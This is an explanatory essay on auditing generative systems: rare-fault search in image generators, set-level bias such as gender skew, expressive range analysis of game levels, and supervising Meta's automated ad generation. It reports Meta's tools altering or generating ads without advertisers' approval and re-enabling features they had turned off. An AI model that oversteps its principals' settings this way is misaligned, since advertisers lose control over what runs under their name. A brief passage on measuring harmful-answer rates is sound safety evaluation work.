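Some of the groups may also be grading errors. The grader's answers matched people's on 96% of questions about objects but only about 85% of those about attributes. A grader that misreads one attribute may repeat the error on hundreds of different objects.

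The full search of Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated about 11 million pictures. A team that only needs examples of failures can stop much earlier. Chen and colleagues trained a small model during the search to predict which prompts would fail, and tested those first. Among prompts with two attributes, they found the first 10,000 failing groups after testing about 12,500 prompts.

### Helping a person decide what to look for

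FailureAtlas checks whether a picture matches its prompt. A person may notice problems that this kind of check misses, but people often search unsystematically. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had audited AI systems. These auditors most often looked at about ten images at a time, though some had reviewed hundreds, and many relied on intuition or personal experience to decide what to check.

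Huang and colleagues built a tool, also called Vipera, to give this work more structure. The auditor enters a prompt and gets a batch of images and a diagram showing the objects in them and each object's attributes. For pictures of a doctor, the diagram might branch from the doctor to clothing and then to its colour, with a bar chart of how often each colour appears. A language model suggests further attributes to check and new prompts to try. The auditor can accept or ignore these suggestions and bookmark images as evidence.

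In the preliminary study, the five auditors spent five minutes examining 30 images without the diagram and then five minutes with it. With the diagram, they noticed abnormalities they had missed before, and they said it worked as a checklist. Since everyone used the diagram second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Three auditors found the diagram too dense to go through, so Huang and colleagues let users customise the final version.

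They then compared the finished tool with three reduced versions in an experiment with 24 people, four of them expert auditors. People with both the diagram and the language model's suggestions explored more prompts, images and criteria than people without guidance. The combination also reduced their workload on average. Exploring more widely should help people find unfamiliar faults, but planting faults and counting how many were found would test this more directly.

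### Whether a fault exists and how often it occurs

One faulty picture is enough to prove that a fault exists, but a search can't show how often the fault occurs, because the searcher chooses prompts in order to find it. In FailureAtlas, the program first tested the prompts it ranked as most likely to fail, and 80% of the first 12,500 two-attribute prompts failed, compared with 44% of all the two-attribute prompts it eventually tested. Even 44% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, because the prompts came from a constructed list and users don't choose evenly from that list.

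To estimate how many failures a prompt will cause, an operator also needs to know how often people use it. If one request in ten million is for a dusty chopstick and half of those pictures fail, that prompt causes one failure in 20 million pictures. FailureAtlas would report it. FailureAtlas would not report a prompt that fails only 1% of the time, even if that prompt accounts for one request in 1,000 and so causes one failure in 100,000 pictures, 200 times as many.

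A search that finds nothing is weak evidence too. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck, and that it can find cases too rare ever to come up in use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating rare events from exploring them, and says the study of both in language models is "still in its infancy".

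Importance sampling can both find examples of faults and estimate how often they occur, because it attaches a weight to each example. Wu and Hilton note that any method of searching for bad inputs can become an estimation method if the researcher can calculate the weights. An operator can therefore estimate a fault rate from a search if they record how likely the search was to try each prompt and know how common that prompt is among users. Most searches don't include such a record, so they produce only a list of examples.

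### When the forecast does not carry over

Each of these estimates applies to a particular mix of requests. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19%, so a test that included only the first wording would miss nearly all of the risk.

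They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" requests were new versions of requests in the test. Real users will also ask about subjects that the test left out.

Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past requests or a small trial release. This works only while people keep asking for similar things. Requests to Grok may have changed within days of Musk publicising the editing feature, in which case a forecast based on the previous month's requests would have been of little use. People who want to provoke a fault also change their requests in response to what the model refuses.

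Rare faults are also hard to grade, since most of the grader's flags will be false alarms. Importance sampling only partly solves this. Suppose a grader with 99.9% specificity, instead of the owner, read the 1,000 test posters. In about one audit in five, it would wrongly flag at least one of the 250 posters with neither the children nor the brewery, which would inflate the estimate roughly 5,000-fold. Missed faults distort the estimate less, since a grader that caught 80% of the real faults would lower it from 80 to 64. A person should therefore check every flagged output that has a large weight, and there will usually be few of them.

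Most research on estimating rare outputs concerns text, including *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). Wu and Hilton cite a 2019 computer vision paper by Webb and colleagues, but it dealt with image classifiers. Comparable estimates for image generators are hard to find. Extrapolation should work in principle, because it needs only repeated samples from the generator and a grader. Importance sampling is straightforward for a generator with known settings, like the one that makes the posters, but harder for an image model that starts from noise. An operator could change the distribution of the noise and calculate the weights, but a picture typically starts from thousands of random numbers, so a few images with very large weights could determine the estimate.

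All these methods also need someone to describe the fault first. Jones and colleagues specified texts and key terms, Angell and colleagues used graders with written instructions from earlier research, and FailureAtlas can report a tomato of the wrong colour but not an insulting picture that matches its prompt. An owner who has never thought about breweries and schoolchildren has no reason to build a test version in which the two often appear together. That owner may do better to look through a varied batch of posters first, as Vipera's users do, and then estimate the rate of any faults found.

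## Faults that only the whole set of outputs shows

Suppose an image generator makes 100 portraits of doctors, and 97 of them show men. Every portrait is well drawn and believable, so a reviewer who judges them one at a time approves all 100. The people responsible would also have accepted each portrait, but they might still object to the collection.

A set-level fault is a property that would make the people responsible reject a set of outputs even though they would accept each output on its own. The designs may be too similar, they may stereotype a group of people, or a whole kind of design may be missing.

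Adding reviewers does not help much. If ten people review ten portraits each, at least seven of them see only men. In practice, the doctors would also be mixed with other pictures. If one picture in 200 shows a doctor, someone who reviews 1,260 pictures a day sees about six doctors. If all six are men, that is easy to overlook among more than a thousand other pictures.

Deleting portraits is a poor remedy too. To get equal numbers of men and women, the operator would have to delete 94 acceptable portraits and keep six.

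Counting can reveal these faults. If the 100 portraits are a random sample, men probably make up between 91% and 99% of all the doctors the generator portrays. But someone has to think of counting men, and it is less obvious what to count in a game level or a poster.

### Ten thousand levels on one plot

Researchers who study game levels can examine a whole set of outputs with a method called expressive range analysis. Smith and Whitehead introduced it in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (2010), using their own generator, Launchpad, which makes levels for games in which a character runs and jumps from left to right. They generated 10,000 levels, scored each on two measures and plotted how many levels had each combination of scores. They then changed the generator's settings and compared the plots.

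The first measure, linearity, is how closely a level's platforms follow a straight line. The program fits one line to the midpoints of the platforms and averages the platforms' distances from it. A score of 0 means the level is straight, and a staircase with even steps counts as straight. The second measure, leniency, estimates how forgiving a level is. Gaps, enemies and falls each score 1, springs and crushing "stompers" score 0.5, moving platforms score −0.5, and jumps without a gap score −1. Despite the measure's name, a higher score means a less forgiving level.

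With Launchpad's standard settings, the generated levels lean clearly towards straight layouts and slightly towards unforgiving ones. Strongly winding levels are rare. This pattern is visible in a graph with linearity on the horizontal axis and leniency on the vertical axis, covered by small hexagons that are lighter where there are more levels. If the generator had no bias, the light area would spread widely.

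Smith and Whitehead could easily explain the lean towards harsh levels, because most of the components they scored count as harsh, but the lean towards straight levels surprised them. They traced it to a small change made late in development. Because their early levels had seemed to lack patterns, they had made the program slightly more likely to repeat a component it had just used. Several upward jumps in a row make a staircase, which is straight. In their other plots, levels with longer or denser rhythms of jumps were straighter still, which fits this explanation because such rhythms offer more chances to repeat a component. Smith and Whitehead write that without the analysis they would never have realised how much the change affected the levels. No single level would have revealed it, because a staircase is not a fault in a level.

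The plots also showed how individual settings affected variety. Evenly spaced jumps gave the most variety, while irregular rhythms reduced it, probably because they left too little time for long jumps. Filters can also reduce variety. When Smith and Whitehead kept only the roughly 100 levels that best fitted a straight target line, they lost almost all the winding ones, but filtering for the desired mix of components kept a good range.

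However, these plots could not show that some kinds of level were missing. Launchpad never makes levels with hidden areas to explore or a choice of paths, which Smith and Whitehead knew from the program's design. A level with two paths could have the same linearity and leniency as one with a single path, so its absence leaves no gap in the plot.

### What two measures leave out

Designs can vary widely on the two measures shown in a plot and still be nearly identical on a third. A shop might plot its posters by brightness and amount of text and find that they fill the whole plot, even though every poster shows the same dog.

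One response is to plot more pairs of measures. *Expanding Expressive Range* (Summerville, 2018) uses corner plots, which arrange the plots for many pairs in one figure, to make it harder for researchers to pick out flattering examples of a generator's work. This works well for four measures, which form six pairs, but 18 measures form 153 pairs, and a reader has to decide which plots to trust.

In *The Right Variety*, Withington and Tokarchuk (2023) looked for a way to choose one pair of measures for plotting levels. They argue that a good pair meets three conditions. Playable levels should be spread evenly over the plot, so that an area isn't empty merely because levels there would be impossible to finish. The two measures should not be strongly correlated, since the second would then add little information. Together they should correlate with the measures left out, so that variety on the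 plot reflects variety in other respects.

They calculated 18 measures for 9,015 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, nearly all made by nine different generators, and ranked all 153 pairs of measures on each condition. The best pair overall combined the density of places where Mario can stand with his average height as a program played the level. It ranked third on the first two conditions but only 39th on the last. The worst pair combined the number of solid blocks with the number of solid blocks next to other solid blocks, which are almost the same measure. Pairs that combined a measure of the level's layout with a measure of how the program played it took 15 of the 20 places at the top of the rankings, although they made up only about half of all pairs.

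Even the best pair misses much of what the other 16 measures capture. Its average correlation with them, using the stronger of the two correlations for each measure, was 0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in a measure's ranking. No pair did better than 0.61. Withington and Tokarchuk did not test whether people learn more from the plots their method favours, and they call the work an early exploration. The method can also select only from measures that somebody has already listed, so ranking pairs would not recover the doctors' gender if an auditor had never thought to record it.

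### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Designs can also differ in ways that nobody notices. Kate Compton, who worked on the game *Spore*, calls this the problem of 10,000 bowls of oatmeal. In Rabii and Cook's retelling (*Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, 2023), every bowl is unique, but that does not make it interesting. According to Game Developer's report of a talk she gave, Compton found good planets for *Spore* by looking through as many as she could and listing the seeds that produced good ones. This removes ugly planets, but the planets on the list can still be similar to one another.

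Rabii and Cook prove a result that helps explain why a huge output space can be so dull. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program, together with its input, that produces a given object. A row of 1,000 zeros has a low complexity because a very short program can print it. If a generator's code is |*G*| bits long and it can make *N* different designs, the complexity *K*\* of its most complex design satisfies:

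log₂ *N* ≤ *K*\* ≤ |*G*| + log₂ *N*

The upper limit holds because the generator's code and a design's input together reproduce that design, and log₂ *N* bits can identify any one of *N* inputs. The lower limit holds because there are too few short programs for every design to have its own.

If the code and word lists of the shop with 1,000 slogans take up 4,000 bits, its most complex slogan has a complexity of at most about 4,010 bits. If the owner then prints a serial number from 1 to 1,000 in the corner of each poster, the shop has a million designs instead of 1,000, but the limit rises by only ten bits, plus the few needed to print the number. To raise it much further, the owner has to put more into the program, which Rabii and Cook compare to the designer's knowledge.

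This result limits complexity, but complexity doesn't measure how interesting the outputs are. A screen of random dots is extremely complex, yet most people would mistake one such screen for another. Finding out whether people notice a difference requires tests with people.

In *Understanding Mario*, Summerville, Mariño and colleagues (2017) compared measures of short Mario levels with 2,715 ratings by volunteers. Leniency had a correlation of 0.53 with how difficult people found a level, while a simple count of the enemies reached 0.72. Two volunteers who had rated the same levels agreed at 0.80, so the count was close to the best one could expect. For looks, the best measure reached only 0.23, but the two volunteers agreed at only 0.38. All the levels came from one generator, which made levels harder mainly by adding enemies, so the count might do worse on levels from other generators.

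These volunteers rated individual levels, so their ratings don't show whether a set seemed varied. A set could range from easy to hard and still feel like the same level repeated. Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis, in *Evaluating content generators*, recommend using player questionnaires alongside plots, and a shop can do something similar by asking people to compare designs directly.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 posters in 20 layouts, but 905 posters share one layout and the other 19 layouts have five posters each. If someone draws two posters at random, the chance that their layouts match is the sum of the squared shares, 0.905² + 19 × 0.005², or about 82%. Ecologists call this sum Simpson's index and use it to describe how varied the species in a place are. One divided by the sum is the effective number of layouts, here 1.2. If all 20 layouts were equally common, the chance of a match would be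 5% and the effective number would be 20.

With this measure, nobody has to define the layouts first. The owner can show people 200 random pairs of posters and ask whether a customer would see the two as the same design. At ten seconds a pair, this takes about half an hour, and a result of 82% would have a margin of error of about five points. The owner learns how often two posters look the same, and can then look through the matching pairs to find out what they share.

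### Change from one stage or version to the next

An expressive range plot describes only a generator's finished outputs, but many generators work in stages, and an operator may want to know which stage caused a problem. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (Hervé, Withington and colleagues, 2023) studied programs that build a settlement on an existing *Minecraft* map. The researchers calculated 13 measures of what a player could see or reach from places on the map, such as the longest line of sight, before and after each program ran. For each place, they drew an arrow from its old position on the plot to its new one, then went into the game to look at the places with the longest arrows.

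They did this for two of the 20 settlements entered in a competition, comparing 2% of the places on the map. The arrows led them to a varied set of visible changes, though less so for the program that had transformed the map more thoroughly. The method isolates the effect of one stage but does not track drift over months. Alvarez, Font and colleagues (2021) come closer to tracking drift with temporal expressive range analysis, which follows how a search for game levels changes with each step of a person's editing. They tested it on recorded design sessions.

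An operator worried about updates can more simply repeat the same count, with the same requests, after each update. If men make up 60% of 1,000 generated doctors before an update and 70% of 1,000 afterwards, the ten-point increase has a margin of error of about four points.

Hervé and colleagues used principal component analysis to combine 13 measures into two, so that they would fit on a flat plot. The two combinations kept about 65% of the variation in the original measures. Combining them made the plots harder to read, because two places can have identical arrows for completely different reasons. To find those reasons, a reader has to check the original measures or visit the places.

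This problem is worse for pictures. Portraits have no obvious equivalent of linearity, so an auditor may use a neural network to turn each picture into hundreds of numbers and then reduce those to two. Withington and Tokarchuk have tried network features on game levels, because the designer then doesn't have to define which kind of variety matters. But a network's numbers usually have no names, whereas a reader of the Minecraft plots could look up that the main combination gave most weight to long lines of sight and a lack of clutter. If the portraits form two clusters, the auditor has to open pictures from each to find out whether they differ by gender, background colour or something else.

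In *Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems*, Boucher, Smith and Telliel aim to bring expressive range analysis to generative AI, and sort existing approaches along five axes. One axis runs from methods that ignore what the content means to methods that depend on it. An auditor of generated portraits might use the first kind to look for unexpected clusters and the second to count what turns up.

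### An audit of lawyers, librarians and scientists

Audits for demographic skew usually start with a measure chosen for its meaning. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) examined how masculine or feminine the people in generated pictures looked. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, three gender-neutral prompts, for a lawyer, a librarian and a scientist.

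They varied the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt affects the picture. At each step from noise to picture, the model predicts what noise to remove, once with the prompt and once without it. It then combines the two predictions:

combined prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At a guidance scale (*w*) of 1, the model follows its prediction with the prompt, and at 8 it multiplies the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt by eight. A higher scale gives pictures that fit the prompt more closely, but it can also make them less varied and change the mix of people in them. The findings of an audit at one scale may therefore not hold at another.

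Rahman and colleagues generated 7,600 pictures for each prompt, using 1,000 seeds at six scales and 200 of those seeds at eight more. CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, scored each picture from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine). The fairness gap is the distance between the average score and 0.5, and the audit reports the largest gap at any scale tested.

Rahman and colleagues calculated the reported gaps from simulated scores, not directly from these pictures. They used the pictures to train and check a small predictor that simulates how the score develops as a picture takes shape. The predictor takes about a quarter of a second per score, compared with five seconds to make and score a picture. The researchers simulated 1,000 scores for each prompt and scale, and repeated the audit with StayFair, a modification meant to reduce skew.

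| Prompt | Largest gap, standard model (90% interval) | Largest gap with StayFair (90% interval) | Conclusion for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468, masculine | 0.162 to 0.263 | Violation |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506, feminine | 0.338 to 0.439 | Violation |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168 | 0.041 to 0.142 | Inconclusive |

Rahman and colleagues had set a tolerance of 0.10 in advance. They report a violation if the whole interval lies above it and call the result inconclusive if the interval includes it. For the standard model, the lawyers' average score was between about 0.87 and 0.97 at the worst scale. (A gap cannot really exceed 0.5, but the formula for the interval ignores that limit.)

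The intervals account for chance variation in 1,000 simulated scores but not for the predictor's own errors. Rahman and colleagues measured those errors separately for the standard model by comparing simulated scores with those of real pictures. The two differed by at most 0.056 for the lawyer and 0.070 for the librarian. Subtracting these differences from the lower ends of the intervals still leaves gaps of more than 0.3, so the predictor's errors do not change either conclusion. For the scientist, the difference reached 0.093, nearly as large as the tolerance, and a bigger simulation would not settle the question.

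Errors by CLIP are a separate problem, since both the real and the simulated scores depend on it. An average score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of the lawyers look like men. Nine in ten could look clearly masculine and one clearly feminine, or all ten could look fairly masculine. The audit covered only three prompts and one old model, so it can't show how skewed current image generators are. It does show that a correction can reduce a gap substantially for one prompt and barely change it for another.

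### Choosing the distribution

Rahman and colleagues compared the scores with 0.5 because they chose equal representation as their standard. Their method works with any other standard, but it cannot show which one is right.

Suppose 60% of the doctors in some country are men, and a generator shows men in 65% of its portraits of doctors. If the tolerance is ten percentage points, the generator fails when the standard is equal numbers of men and women but passes when the standard is the country's actual workforce. People can defend either standard. Equal numbers avoid suggesting to a child that medicine is for men, while the workforce figure suits someone illustrating a report on hospitals as they are. A generator that shows men in 97 of 100 portraits fails both tests, so an operator can sometimes act before people agree on a standard. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which pictures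 of occupations were more skewed than the occupations themselves.

Whoever chooses the standard must also specify which set of outputs it applies to. Suppose a system generates pictures of 100 doctors, 97 of them men, and 100 nurses, 97 of them women. Half of the 200 people are women, so an audit of all medical staff together would find no gender skew, even though the pictures of each profession are strongly stereotyped. Google made a related mistake when it tuned Gemini to show a range of people regardless of the request.

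Whether sameness is a fault also depends on what people want from the system. A bank may want all its posters to look alike. Smith and Whitehead regard Launchpad's bias towards straight levels as unwanted, but they also imagine a designer who wants long, straight levels for players to race through. Rabii and Cook mention games that keep the number of possible outputs small so that players can learn what to expect.

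It is best to write down the reference, the tolerance and the set before anyone sees the results, because an operator who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find a standard the generator meets. Meeting the standard may require changing the generator. Without that change, an operator who wants to publish 100 portraits of doctors, half of them women, would have to generate about 1,700 and discard most of the men.

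## Supervising a system whose designs nobody reads

A shop that owns its generator can draw samples, plot the outputs and search for rare faults. Many businesses do none of this. They approve a generator, or leave another company's feature turned on, and see only a few of the designs that go out under their name.

### From monitoring to supervision

A supervisor needs to know what the system produces as well as have the power to intervene. The supervisor can learn little about the designs from the settings when those settings interact, or when chance and strangers' requests affect the result. If the system also releases most designs without anyone in the business reading them, the business has no other way to find a fault before a member of the public sees it. The supervisor can still delete the design, but some of the harm has already happened.

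In 2025, the clothing brand True Classic's best-performing ad on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, showed a young man in a matching fleece set. Meta's software replaced him with a generated picture of a cheerful grandmother in an armchair, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider. The brand usually aims its ads at men aged 30 to 45. The new ad ran for several days before customers told True Classic about it.

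The argument's weak point is its assumption that if nobody reads the designs, nobody knows what they contain. An owner who reads a random sample of 3,000 posters knows a good deal about a million others. The argument therefore holds only if nobody takes a sample, if a sample would probably miss the fault that matters, or if the person responsible has no designs to sample.

### Factories and newspapers

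A bolt manufacturer doesn't inspect every bolt, and a newspaper publisher doesn't read every article before it goes to press. Hardly anyone thinks they have lost control of their businesses, so it may seem odd to demand more of someone who runs a generative design system.

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 bolts a day and a worker measures 200 of them. If 2% were too thick, there would be less than a 2% chance that all 200 would pass. A gauge is enough to tell whether a bolt is too thick, and the rest of the batch is still in the warehouse. A customer who gets a bad bolt throws it away and takes another.

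The comparison holds for a generator whose faults are just as cheap, reversible and easy to measure. Suppose a shop has a million poster designs and sells 1,000 posters a month, and 2% of those sold have such dull colours that the customer wants a refund. At $15 each, the refunds cost $300 a month. Checking every design for five seconds would take nearly 1,400 hours and cost about $35,000 at $25 an hour, which is almost ten years of refunds. The shop would do better to check a sample and give refunds.

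But one of the million designs may also be an insult that would cost the shop $500,000. A sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it. If the insult exists, reviewers who read everything but miss 30% of such faults would save the shop $350,000 on average. Reading everything would therefore roughly break even if the owner thought the collection had a one in ten chance of containing such a design. The generator and the cost of reading are the same in both cases, and only the fault differs.

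A newspaper is a poorer comparison. The publisher hasn't read every article, but relies on the reporter who wrote it and usually an editor who has read it, either of whom can raise the alarm. When a generator publishes a design by itself, there may be nobody who has read it.

The factory manager also has the advantage of keeping the bolts in the factory's own warehouse, while an advertiser whose platform changes its ads has to rely on the platform to show what it has released.

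### How much of an advertisement a person approves

Some automated ads get as much human review as any other ad, and some get none. Search Engine Journal's *Should You Use Auto-Generated Creative?* (2026), by a Microsoft Advertising employee, sorts them by how much the advertiser approves before the ad runs.

| How the ad comes about | What a person has approved | What can still surprise that person |
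|---|---|---|
| A tool suggests pictures or texts and the advertiser chooses among them | Each suggestion | Little, after a careful look |
| Software assembles the ad as a page loads, from pictures and texts on file | Each piece | Combinations and crops |
| Software makes new pictures or texts after the campaign has started | At most, the use of the feature | Anything the software can make |

Whether an ad contains AI-generated material doesn't determine its row. A marketer can generate a picture and study it for an hour before approving it, and software can assemble an ad entirely from photographs and sentences that people made.

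Assembly causes the same problem as the poster generator with eight settings. An advertiser who supplies ten pictures, ten headlines and four descriptions has approved 24 pieces but released 400 possible ads. Reading all 400 takes about half an hour, but real campaigns can be much larger. In Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation*, an agency head recalls a client who asked for 300 pieces. Once his team had planned for four target groups and five new concepts for each, the job needed 1,000. Running each of these with five texts and in five formats would produce 25,000 versions, which would take about 35 hours to read.

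A reviewer could check every text once and every format once, reading only 10,000 items. But this would miss faults that come from combining a text with a format, such as an offer whose conditions appear in a part of the picture that one format cuts off. Ori Gold, who runs the agency Bench Media, describes similar faults in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), including crops that cover a disclaimer or logo and rewritten texts that change the meaning of an offer. He says they happen often enough that his agency now routinely checks for them.

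Ads that a platform generates after launch are harder to supervise, because even the individual pieces are new. Search Engine Journal notes that advertisers can generally see and control these ads in the platform's reports, but by then the public has already seen them. Supervision may become harder still. *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's developer page for its Muse Image model mentions personalising pictures for each user, and a picture made for one person might never be seen by anyone else.

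### What Meta lets an advertiser preview

Advantage+ creative is Meta's set of tools for generating and altering ads. Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, a guide for programmers, lists 18 features, each with its own switch, and says that eight support previews. Those eight include generated backgrounds and expanded images, but not stickers, which Meta describes as AI-generated, or automatic translation, which a marketer who speaks only one language can hardly check alone. Another feature shows a relevant public comment beneath the ad, so a member of the public writes part of what viewers see.

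The program requests a preview by naming one feature. An advertiser who previews the features one at a time may see the image with new edges and the image with added text, but not the added text on the new edges. The poster owner who changed one setting at a time made the same mistake. The eight features form 28 pairs, though the number is often lower because not every feature applies to every ad.

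A preview can also differ from what the public sees. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* (2026) explains that generated backgrounds can be previewed only in the mobile feed, the only placement where the feature currently works. If the preview for the advertiser's own products isn't ready, Meta shows a stock example and marks it as pending. An advertiser who approves the ad at that point hasn't seen its actual background.

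Meta's arrangement for text is better. When a program creates an ad with generated texts in the usual way, the ad stays paused until someone activates it, so it won't run just because a busy advertiser did nothing. The program can also retrieve all the suggested texts before the ad is activated. But if a suggestion is bad, Meta tells the advertiser to create a new ad without the feature, which removes the good suggestions too.

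These guides cover ads that other companies' software sends to Meta. For those ads, most features stay off unless the software turns them on. But agencies say that several features are on by default in their ordinary accounts.

### Switches that do not stay off

The clothing brand Snag Tights noticed strange changes to its ads in the summer of 2025. Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* reports that Meta's tools had made the changes without the brand's knowledge. In Glossy's *Meta is auto generating AI ads for its advertisers*, chief executive Brie Read says she had opted out of every feature she could, but Meta was still altering 5% of each advertiser's ads. One altered picture showed a woman with three legs. Others made models thinner or replaced Black models with white women.

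Anyone would reject a picture of a model with three legs. But a reviewer who saw only the picture of a thin white model would probably approve it, because the fault is that it differs from the photograph the brand had chosen, and a reviewer has to see both to notice that.

Meta told Marketing Brew that it runs its tests on a small share of ad impressions (the times an ad appears on someone's screen). The company running the ad can easily miss the altered versions even when the public sees many of them. If Meta altered 5% of an ad's impressions at random, a marketer who looked at the ad 20 times would have a 36% chance of seeing only the original, while a campaign with a million impressions would show 50,000 altered ones.

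Meta also says that advertisers can opt out of these tests at any time in their account settings, and it turned off testing for Snag Tights when the brand asked. But the agency Formada Social wrote that features came back on when it duplicated ads it had already approved. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, which draws on Business Insider's interviews with eight advertisers and agency executives, mentions a bug that turned AI settings back on. Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch compared the constant search for new features to Whac-A-Mole.

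A Meta spokesperson told Marketing Brew that since March 2026 the company has saved an advertiser's decision to opt out of Advantage+ creative and applied it to future campaigns. Before that, new campaigns defaulted to opting in. The change should remove much of the rechecking, but complaints continued. In August, Susan Harangi of Edge Marketing told Gray that Meta could turn on features in ads that her agency had launched before those features existed.

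In November, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a discovery by the marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen. Meta could take discounts from a shop's website and show them in a copied ad, even if the shop had turned promotions off on the original, because a second setting in a different tool, Commerce Manager, allowed it. An advertiser who checked only the ad's settings would have seen promotions marked "off".

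The later complaints show that an advertiser's ability to refuse generated content depends on knowing where all of Meta's switches are, including newly added ones. They don't show that the March change failed, since it covered future campaigns, while Harangi was talking about ads already running and Van der Hallen's discounts came from another part of Meta's software.

These reports don't show how common the faults are. Journalists spoke mostly to advertisers with complaints, and Meta says millions of advertisers find its tools valuable. Meta could measure the rate by sampling its generated ads and asking the advertisers which they would have rejected, but an outsider couldn't easily do this.

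### The case for automation

Automated tools save time and let an advertiser use more formats than a small team could prepare by hand. They may also attract more customers. Search Engine Journal cites an unnamed 2025 study in which auto-generated ads had a 19% higher click rate than ordinary ads, but the figure is hard to apply to any particular advertiser without details of the comparison.

Harangi's agency ran a small test for an online shop. It kept the product image and text the same and let Meta generate a new background for one version. Over a month, the generated version led to five purchases and the original to none, but Meta spent twice as much on the generated version. If both had been equally effective for the money, there would still have been about a 13% chance that all five purchases came from the generated version. Harangi draws no broad conclusion from the test.

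Daniel Johnson, a partner at another agency, told Marketing Brew that he regularly tests Meta's creative tools and consistently gets worse results than with other AI systems. Meta says its data shows that automation works better for most advertisers. It also reports a 14% improvement in ad quality from changes to Andromeda, its system for matching ads to people. Andromeda selects ads, so this figure doesn't measure the quality of generated pictures.

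Gold similarly thinks that Meta is very good at deciding which approved ad to show to whom, but not yet reliable enough to decide what a brand should say or how its ads should look. His agency is automating more of the selection while keeping people in charge of the content. This seems a sensible response to the evidence, and it keeps much of the benefit of automation without releasing designs that nobody has read.

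Selection can still make a fault worse. Gold points out that an ad may get more clicks and yet mislead the customer. If nine honest versions each get clicks from 1% of viewers and a tenth version gets 3% because it wrongly promises half price, software that favours clicks will show the tenth version more often. Something like this may have happened in 2025. In AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025), two advertisers say that Meta's promotion tool sometimes found old sale prices in an account and made them the default offers, usually favouring the larger discounts. Another ad offered 100% off because the account contained codes for sending free gifts.

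Checking can also use up the time that generative tools save. Gold and David Halter of Dentsu both told Gray that unreliable tools move work from production to checking. A fair comparison of costs has to include those hours and the occasional fault that gets through.

### What the law means by human control

The oversight rules in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, which leaves out most tools that make slogans, pictures or ads. Article 50 covers many more of these tools, but it deals with marking and labelling. Providers have to mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, has to disclose that it is artificial. The text needs no disclosure if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds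 editorial responsibility for it. This exception doesn't cover pictures, and most advertisements are not text of that kind.

Meta's ad labels show why labelling is a weak substitute for supervision. Meta puts "AI info" in an ad's menu if its tools created the image or changed it materially, and beside the word "Sponsored" if the image includes a photorealistic generated person. Minor changes such as resizing get no label, so a crop that removes a disclaimer might not get one either. The label also informs viewers rather than the advertiser. True Classic's customers might have learned from it that the grandmother was AI-generated, but the company would still have needed someone to tell it that she was in the ad.

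Control matters for a different reason in American copyright law, where it helps determine who is an author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, partly because the same prompt can produce many different results. Users can still claim authorship of what they add themselves, for example by arranging or modifying the material. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the human authorship requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but it didn't have to decide how much human control is enough because the applicant had named a machine as the only author.

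A business can therefore have too little control over a picture to own the copyright and still be responsible for it. Both can be true because copyright rewards people for contributing to a work, while advertising rules protect customers. This combination is harder to defend when the business neither asked for the picture nor knew about it.

Meta's contracts come close to that position. When Business Insider asked about the faults, a spokesperson said the company's terms make advertisers responsible for reviewing what the AI produces. One complaint was about an ad for the outdoor retailer REI that showed a bicycle with two handlebars. REI said Meta had enrolled it in the feature automatically, and a retailer can't review AI output it doesn't know about.

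According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026), Meta's current terms, which date from May 2024, make advertisers who use or post generated content solely responsible for deciding whether it is accurate and suitable. The proposed terms would also have made them solely responsible for the results of features that Meta enables automatically. Meta had paused the new terms by early November 2026 and gave no date for a revised version.

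National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026), written before the pause, objects that the customer would bear the risk while having the least insight into how the model behaves. Liability can encourage people to take care only if they can do something about the fault. Here Meta could often prevent the fault with less work than the customer. If just 100,000 advertisers each spent an hour a month rechecking their switches, that would equal about 700 full-time jobs, whereas Meta could make their choices last by changing its software once.

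### A record of every variant

A useful log would store each variant beside the approved original, with the settings used, the dates it ran and the number of people who saw it. The agency with 25,000 versions could then read 300 chosen at random in 25 minutes. If it found no faults, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the 25,000 were faulty. It could also compare altered models with the original photographs, or list every variant that mentions a price.

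The same record would help with marketing. In a column described by Rijo, Liz DeAngelis of the agency Brainlabs argues that if Meta keeps changing ads without approval or a detailed report of the changes, a brand may see better results without learning what caused them. She would test the tools, but on a limited part of a campaign with a clear comparison.

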